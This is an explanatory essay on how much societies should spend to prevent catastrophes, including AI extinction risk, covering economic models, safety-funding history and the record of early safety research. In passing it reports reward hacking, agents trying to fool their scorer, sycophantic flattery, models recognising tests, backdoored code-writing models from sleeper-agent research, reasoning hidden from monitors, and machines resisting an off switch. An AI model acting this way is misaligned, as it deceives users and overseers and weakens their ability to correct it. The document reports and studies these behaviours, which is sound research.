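| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
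| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one of the two catastrophes is best. After paying for that, the society would give up at most 33% of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

Other dangers also affect how much the first programme is worth. The society would pay 40% to prevent the first catastrophe when it faces others too, but only 33% if that were the only one. The amount rises because, in Martin and Pindyck's model, a later catastrophe leaves survivors who are poorer and need the saved income more. Thorstad's model gives the opposite result because a later catastrophe ends everything, including what the earlier rescue saved.

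They also applied the method to seven dangers, using rough and partly subjective numbers. Preventing each one was worth the cost on its own. With γ at 2, however, the best plan left out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ at 4, it included the climate catastrophe but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

These interactions matter when programmes take a few per cent of the economy, as all seven did. A $1 billion research budget is about a thousandth of 1% of world output. Martin and Pindyck accept that the usual test works for projects this small, provided there are not too many of them. Even 100 such budgets would come to only 0.1% of world output, so a funder can assess research on each danger almost separately, though the remedies it produces may have to compete with one another.

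### How likely does the danger have to be?

A break-even calculation, like the one for the 1976 swine flu vaccine, doesn't require an exact probability. The funder only has to judge whether the probability of the danger is above the break-even point.

Suppose a ten-year research programme costs $100 million a year. If the danger is real, it will kill a million Americans, a loss of $14.2 trillion at the current official value of a statistical life. Researchers have a 10% chance of finding a cheap remedy that would save half of those people. The break-even probability is:

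*p* = $1 billion / ($14.2 trillion × 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14%

The programme is worth funding if the danger has more than about a 1 in 700 chance of being real. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% can therefore both support it without settling their disagreement.

The calculation still includes a guess about whether the research will succeed. If the chance of finding a remedy is 1% instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises to 1.4%. The chance of success is often easier to discuss than the probability of the catastrophe, because researchers can describe the experiments they plan and reviewers can compare them with past work. A programme that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money, since research on another danger might break even at a much lower probability.

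### Regret and agreed signs

Another method uses no probability at all. For each choice, the funder asks how much worse the result could be than the best that was possible, and picks the choice whose worst regret is smallest. Take the earlier example of a $200 billion programme that would prevent $8 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion study that misses 30% of real dangers and gives a false positive 5% of the time. The regrets, averaged over the study's possible results, are:

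| Choice | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $7.8 trillion | $0 |
| Study first, then follow the result | $2.3 trillion | $11 billion |
| Buy the programme now | $0 | $200 billion |

Buying the programme has the smallest worst regret, so this rule favours it. But the rule would favour buying just as strongly if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which brings back Pascal's mugging. The rule makes sense only for dangers that have already passed some test of plausibility. The table is more useful than the rule because it shows that studying first removes 70% of the regret of doing nothing and, if the danger isn't real, costs about a twentieth as much as buying the programme.

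A funder can also start small and decide in advance what evidence would justify spending more. Suppose a sceptic thinks a danger has a 0.1% chance of being real and a worried colleague says 10%. They agree on a sign that is ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. If it appears, the sceptic should move to about 1% and the colleague to about 53%. They still disagree, but the sceptic's estimate is now above the 0.14% break-even point, so the sceptic should support the research. They should also agree on what findings would justify cutting the budget, or a programme that finds nothing may continue out of habit.

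Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters should predict measurable milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, and that governments should become quicker to respond to new evidence. This approach fails if warning signs never appear, or appear too late for anyone to prepare.

### Restrictions and research

Narayanan and Kapoor object mostly to burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when some people bear much more of the burden than others. They support policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Some research meets that standard, because better ways to make vaccines or find faults in AI systems would be useful even if no catastrophe occurred.

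Under the break-even test, a bad guess affects research and restrictions differently. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 trillion and certainly halve the million deaths in the example. Its benefits would justify its cost only if the danger had at least a 14% chance of being real, which is 100 times the threshold for the research.

If the disaster would kill all 340 million or so Americans, both thresholds fall, to about 1 in 240,000 for the research and 0.04% for the restriction. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI extinction is above both, so taken at face value it would justify the restriction as well, the kind of conclusion Narayanan and Kapoor warn against. But if that estimate is 100 times too high, only the research is worth its cost. A guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100 can therefore support cheap research without settling whether a trillion-dollar restriction is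 justified.

Research can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Thorstad mentions Ord's worry that technology for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards the Earth. Banning mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, while making them, the most direct way to study the danger, could cause the disaster.

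## What do economists calculate should be spent against an AI catastrophe?

A break-even test can show whether one research programme is worth its cost, but not how much a society should spend in total. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, tried to calculate that total for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones assumed that companies will develop advanced AI in any case, and asked what share of national income people should give up to make extinction less likely.

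### One person's choice

In the model, a typical American divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on lowering the risk. After some years there is a single moment of danger, when AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The chance of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximize:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β reduces *V* slightly because it comes later. The main version gives no weight to future generations.

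At the best split, the last dollar does equally well in either use. A dollar of consumption adds *u*′(*c*), and a dollar spent on safety adds −δ′(*x*)β*V*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the best share of income to spend, *s*:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk. The third is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

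Jones chose deliberately low numbers for effectiveness (0.01) and for the risk (1% over the next two decades). He valued a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption at the 2023 level of $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. Even a weak remedy for a small risk seems to justify a large sum because the value of life is so high.

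### From 1.8% to 15.8%

Effectiveness changes with the amount spent, so a full answer needs a curve for how the risk falls:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

The risk before any spending is δ₀, φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the danger arrives in ten years, δ₀ is 1%, and half of that risk is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

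With these numbers, the model's best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
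| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times, with the risk of an AI catastrophe ranging from 0% to 2% and the share of that risk that spending could remove ranging from none to all. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, though optimal spending was still zero in 13% of the draws.

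The 8.1% is an average over draws, each of which gives the right budget for someone who knows the true risk and the true effectiveness of spending. A society that doesn't know them has to choose one budget for all the possibilities, and the average is not necessarily the best choice.

### Why the answer can drop to zero

On this curve the first dollar achieves the most. If it brings less than a dollar of benefit, so does every later dollar, and the best budget is zero. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

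ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger, and *W* is the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption for this purpose, because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. In the baseline, *W* is 1% × ½ × 120 = 0.6 and the product ξ*TW* is ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1%, the product is 0.3 and the best budget is zero. If the risk stays at 1% but spending is a fifth as effective, the product is 0.6 and the best budget is also zero.

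The sudden drop depends on the shape of the returns curve. If returns were logarithmic, the first dollars would achieve so much that some spending would always be worthwhile, though perhaps only a little.

### Ten years of costs

The spending in the baseline result costs more than its benefits are worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person even if a year's income is only $56,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 years of GDP, so a programme costing 1.58 years of GDP can't be worth buying.

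The mismatch comes from the units. The formula includes ten years of progress against the risk, but weighs the value of life against only one year of costs. Counting all ten years of costs makes each dollar of benefit ten times as expensive, so the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same budget.

| Risk without any spending | Best yearly share of GDP, counting one year's cost | Best yearly share of GDP, counting all ten years' costs |
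|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. By a rough estimate, only about one in six of the random draws would justify any spending, instead of two in three. The 1.8% in the simple calculation becomes 0.18% a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year in the United States. This amount stays above zero only because the calculation assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 however small the budget.

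The paper's introduction gets the units right. It takes the $100,000 a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death and spreads it over two decades, which comes to about 5% of income a year before any adjustment for effectiveness.

So the case for very large budgets depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed, or a better remedy. The median estimate of the risk was higher in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, at 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, the corrected formula still gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year, but at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% it gives zero.

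### How much safety does the money buy?

Nobody has measured how spending a year's GDP would change the risk of extinction. Jones acknowledged in slides from August 2025 that the argument from the value of life is incomplete without an estimate of how effective mitigation is. The model assumes this effectiveness, and random draws vary it from useless to almost perfect. The draws show how much the recommended spending depends on effectiveness, but not which value is right.

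The assumption is quite pessimistic about small budgets. In the baseline, the first $31 billion, about 0.1% of American GDP, would lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 290,000. Early work in a neglected field might do much better, but it could also do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and pointed out that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

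### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones begins with the pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while responding to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

But nobody chose 4% as a budget. The loss came from millions of people staying at home and businesses losing customers, partly because people wanted to protect themselves. It was also fairly brief, while the model calls for a decade of spending. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that the 4% was optimal. In an earlier study with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid Covid-19 altogether, assuming it killed 0.44% of people.

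In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at a conference in July 2025, Lashkari called the parallel with Covid-19 thought-provoking but noted that the pandemic caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of responding were well defined. With AI, it is less clear what the money would buy. By January 2026, Jones was using the pandemic mainly as an illustration. Jones told Gilson (2026) that, whether or not the 4% was the right amount, it is easy to justify large spending to avoid outcomes that kill people. That is a fair lesson from the pandemic, but it doesn't help determine how much to spend.

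### Slowing down is also mitigation

The model's total covers everything that might lower the risk, and research may be only a small part of it. Besides safety research, Jones lists slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine. Another idea is to tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

Lashkari doubts that anyone can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. In the model, however, income grows at the same rate whatever people spend on safety. If the main remedy is delay, the largest loss may be forgone growth and medical progress. Jones had studied that trade-off in 2024 and found that if AI raised growth to 10% a year, a society with γ = 1 would accept a one-time 33% risk of extinction in exchange. With γ at 2 or 3, it would accept 2%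 or less, but if AI also halved death rates, even a society with γ = 3 would accept about 25%.

Joshua Gans, another economist at one of the discussions of the paper, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically. He argues in *I think we will be ok* that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also finds that value reassuring, because people who find AI so useful won't threaten to shut it down, and it will have no need to kill them in self-defence. This argument addresses only the danger of an AI defending itself. An AI might also harm people while pursuing resources, and Gans agrees that people could use AI maliciously well before then.

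*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects more broadly that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. This objection affects the choice of risk estimate more than Jones's method, since a reader who thinks harm is unlikely can use a lower estimate.

A newer paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a laboratory that divides its computing power between safety research, making AI more capable, and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so early work protects against more of the later danger. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during an 18-month period of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast. Unlike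 Jones's single curve, the model includes where the resources come from and when the laboratory uses them.

### Learning along the way

In Jones's model, people choose a level of spending once and then wait to find out whether they survive. Real governments would see warning signs, failed experiments and better estimates over the ten years, and could change the budget in response. Lashkari suggests a model in which people decide how fast to adopt AI while they learn how dangerous it is. He also asks whether people who dislike unknown odds should plan for the worst plausible probability.

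The random draws show how the budget changes with the assumptions, but nobody in the model learns which draw is true, so the paper doesn't directly show how the prospect of learning would change the best early budget. That prospect could raise or lower it, as in the climate models. Gan found that fixing the laboratory's split before knowing how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. That is some evidence that a government needn't wait for perfect knowledge, though only within the range of possibilities Gan tested.

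### Is extinction worse than many separate deaths?

Jones treats extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly against the danger but questions whether governments value extinction this way, using asteroid defence as the test case.

Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of American spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each. The calculation treats an asteroid big enough to destroy one city as if it would kill all 340 million Americans. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life, still far below Jones's comparable figure of $7.5 million.

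This is evidence about what governments do rather than what they should do, and the history of NASA's budget suggests that the sums depended partly on other goals. Chevalier's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Staying at home in 2020 mostly protected the people who did it and those around them. If one country funds AI safety work, however, other countries could benefit without paying, or even develop AI faster while that country holds back.

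In the Gilson interview, Jones describes a similar trap among AI companies. Each company may think that the race will go on without it and that it is safer than its rivals. Jones suggests international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, but does not propose a detailed policy.

The main conclusion has changed little since the first version. In the August 2025 slides, Jones said spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify. The published chapter extends the period of danger from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two". By Jones's summary, it still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most cases. In January 2026, when 1% of GDP was more than $310 billion, Jones said that nobody could give an exact figure, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

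### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a large sum by the ordinary method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They want to show that governments should do much more about catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They say that an argument that counts every possible future person would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept.

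They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the three imply a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion, and judge that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, this saves 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure they found, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year:

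$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive in 2025, so the programme passes the test even with cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate.

The crucial estimate, that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, is still a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like this one and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

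Of the programme's roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade. Nearly $300 billion would go to biological threats, including a national system for detecting new germs in wastewater. On the paper's cautious figures, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. In Jones's baseline, the same money would lower it by less than a tenth as much. The two papers use similar values of life and similar levels of risk, so they disagree mainly about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

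### Paying for certain safety

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine a more extreme case, in which AI can do every economically valuable job better than people and takes over the main decisions. They calculate how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk.

Suppose AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and γ is 1.5. The planner would then develop the technology only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%. With γ at 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance.

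Growiec and Prettner report willingness to pay only for γ = 1, which they consider conservative. They calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption would recover from such a cut in about seven years. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, people should be willing to give up about 25%.

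Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is badly underinvesting in AI safety. But they do not estimate what safety work costs or how much risk it removes, so their figures are upper limits on spending rather than recommended budgets.

The 0.28% also depends on an assumption about how well off people already are. The published numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. With γ at 1.5, well-being has an upper limit, and people that rich are already within half a per cent of it, so even enormous growth would add too little well-being to justify more than a small risk to their lives. If people today consumed 100 times the minimum, the same equations would allow a risk of about 6%.

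## What has been spent on AI safety research, and was the early work useful?

Economists have had to guess how much a dollar of AI safety spending lowers the risk. The closest thing to evidence is the field's own history. Funders paid for some of this research years before today's AI systems existed, and we can now check whether anyone uses the results.

### From $9 million to more than $1 billion a year

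The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. But Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder, recorded $43 million in grants for technical safety that year. Most of the gap comes from one $30 million grant for general support to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Funders also record a grant when they promise it, while the recipient may spend it over several years.

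Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports what it has committed since 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field.

| Year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Estimated spending by the whole field |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Giving by effective altruism donors, based on grant records |
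| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord's estimate of all spending to reduce AI risk |
| 2022 | about $73 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's commitments, if the year continues as expected |

The rows measure different things, so the table shows the scale of the growth better than its exact pace. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

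Other philanthropic funders would add roughly $780 million in 2026, based on their published plans and some projections from their giving so far. About $350 million of that would come through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from the Swiss charity Macroscopic. Including Coefficient Giving, the total is about $1.8 billion, compared with roughly $550 million in 2025. The 2026 total is uncertain because the Longview figure is double the amount Longview directed in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

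Governments also began funding the research. Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union announced about $330 million between 2023 and 2025, almost half of it for what is now the UK AI Security Institute. These sums cover different numbers of years, but a rough guess is $100 million a year.

### What the totals miss and what they count twice

Adding funders' totals to recipients' budgets counts the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of one research group, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. The supporters' totals may already include that money. Funders also give to one another. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy.

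Promised money sometimes never arrives. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund awarded about $32 million for AI safety in 2022, but some recipients had to give the money back after FTX collapsed. Multi-year grants also make spending in 2026 look higher than it is, since Redwood Research's $70 million covers two years and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three.

Public grant lists, by contrast, undercount spending. The individually published grants from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026 add up to about $335 million, less than the total Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 alone.

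Some money also goes unspent for lack of people to assess grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, predicts that each new hire would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and warns that without them the money would usually sit in an account. A sceptical reader named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. The reply was that some of them might want other funders or be waiting for review.

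The largest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. One estimate for 2023 was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It was calculated by multiplying the size of the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover other costs. That method works badly now that experiments on large models need so much computing. If a company puts 6% of its research computing into safety, as Anthropic estimated for itself, each $1 billion it spends on research computing includes $60 million for safety.

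### How many people work on it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, and the number of people working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects rose from 100 to 500. For each organisation on a list, the author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess.

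Some of the growth comes from better counting, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept going up and suggested that the count of 600 technical researchers might still be too low, with the true number between 900 and 1,200. The company figures of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI look especially low. The estimates leave out staff who spend only part of their time on safety and many academics who don't call their work AI safety.

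The historical curve has the opposite bias and overcounts people in earlier years, because it uses each organisation's current size for every year. It shows about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was in the field then remembered at most 30.

If the AI safety field kept growing at its 2022 to 2025 pace of about 40% a year, it would have roughly 1,500 people in 2026. Hiring plans suggest it is still growing quickly. FAR.AI intends to go from 15 researchers to more than 30, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

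### Compared with spending on AI development

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 140 times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety the year before. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital, much of it for AI. That is about 700 times the $550 million that philanthropic funders gave to AI safety. But most of the data centres this paid for serve customers or do other work, so the ratio exaggerates the imbalance in research spending.

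Anthropic's 6% is a fairer comparison because it measures safety research against other research at the same company, which got almost 16 times as much computing. But the figure covers a single week, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) notes, and it comes from a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

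A company's promises are a poor measure of the resources it gives to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would give its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

### The sceptics of 2015

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought people might have to deal with both problems one day, perhaps in hundreds of years, but saw no productive way to work on them yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry that people would develop malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

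Many experts agreed that the danger was distant. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed 80 leading AI researchers, and 92.5% said that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, still made a version of Ng's argument in 2023. He compared work on the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one.

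These arguments combine a forecast with a claim about research. The forecast of hundreds of years now looks wrong, since AI agents were breaking into a real company's computers eleven years after Ng spoke. The claim that nobody could do useful work in advance could still be right. The best way to test it is to look at what happened to the main lines of research that began before 2020.

### Learning from human preferences

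It is hard to write down exactly what a person wants from a machine, but often easy to recognise the better of two attempts. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind turned this into a training method. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A neural network then learned a score, *r*, that predicted their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B)))

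If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised getting high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, although nobody had defined a backflip mathematically.

OpenAI later applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and the method or a close variant became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. By one keyword count, the number of papers on such methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

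Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of early safety work that people use every day. Commercial motives also played a larger role in its development than in that of other early safety work. Companies refined the method because it made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell. Academics had also studied learning from preferences before 2017, so somebody would probably have combined it with large language models eventually, perhaps a few years later.

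Nobody has published what the 2017 research cost. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a poor estimate of it because the grant supported the whole laboratory. Some people in the field now regret that grant, including a reader of the grantmaker recruitment post who thought it looked terrible in hindsight. Preference training helped make AI safer to talk to, but also helped start the commercial race that worries many safety researchers.

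The method rewards whatever people approve of, which is a known weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings may have contributed. The problem gets worse when people can't tell whether an answer is right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one remedy, having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Eight years later debate is still a research topic, and Irving's $160 million grant is partly a bet that such problems can be solved.

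### Flawed objectives

A machine can earn the rewards its designers set without doing what they want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

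That year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from several institutions published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It described five problems that researchers could study with existing systems, including unwanted side effects and "reward hacking", which the boat illustrated. The work needed little more than the researchers' time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the paper as an early attempt to understand AI's risks, and argues that the size of those risks depends on how people build the technology.

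The description has held up well. AI companies now test their models for reward hacking, and a 2026 incident described below began with agents trying to fool the program that scored them. The proposed remedies have been less successful. For example, researchers devised penalties for side effects and tested them in simple grid games, but these never became a standard part of training commercial models.

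Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley tried a different remedy, making machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, and the owner switches it off whenever the action would be harmful, the average is +5. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. But if it is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting gains nothing, and may look worse than acting if the owner sometimes makes mistakes.

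Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley $5.6 million in 2016 and another $11 million in 2021. "The Off-Switch Game", a paper by the center's researchers, clarified why a machine that is too sure it knows what people want might resist correction. But companies have mostly trained models on ratings of their answers and on written principles, instead of building in uncertainty about what people want.

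### Looking inside neural networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In 2017, Olah and colleagues at Google began publishing pictures of what individual parts of image-recognition networks respond to. In 2020, at OpenAI, they traced how simple parts, such as detectors for curves, combine into more complex ones. Philanthropic grants specifically for interpretability add up to only about $1 million, because AI companies employed most of the leading researchers.

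Interpretability researchers originally hoped to explain networks completely, but two of the biggest teams have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, so it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months.

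Researchers are having more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used such a tool and found signs in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Similar tools now support the monitors that Anthropic runs on its working systems, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

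The need for them is growing. Developers have caught a lot of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there is less for developers to read.

### The mathematics of idealised agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, spent most of the 2010s on the theory of perfectly rational machines, at one point with a budget of about $7.5 million a year. Its researchers thought people should understand such machines in principle before anyone built one.

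MIRI's best-known result, from 2016, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no practical trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The mathematics is elegant, but no major AI company is known to use it to make its models safer. In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communication and policy.

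Some ideas from this tradition proved more useful than the theorems. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, one of them at MIRI, argued that training might produce a model that has its own aims and behaves well only until training ends. Five years later, to study this, Hubinger led a team at Anthropic that trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment didn't show that such behaviour arises by itself, but fewer people would have thought to look for it without the earlier theory.

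### Were the sceptics right?

The early work that led most directly to practical tools used the AI of its day, such as game-playing programs and image classifiers. Research on machines that nobody could build yet mostly produced concepts and warnings. Ng and LeCun were therefore wrong that useful work had to wait, but they were partly right about work that had no existing system to test it on.

The early research was also cheap. Published grants for AI safety from 2014 to 2019 totalled about $128 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI and $55 million to a new policy centre at Georgetown University. The other grants totalled about $43 million over the six years. Companies and universities paid for additional research, including much of the work that turned out to be useful.

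These well-known examples may not be typical of research from that period. Nobody can say how much later the same ideas would have appeared without safety funding, either. Commercial demand would almost certainly have produced preference training, but it is less clear that it would have produced the work on hidden aims, since no customer was asking for it.

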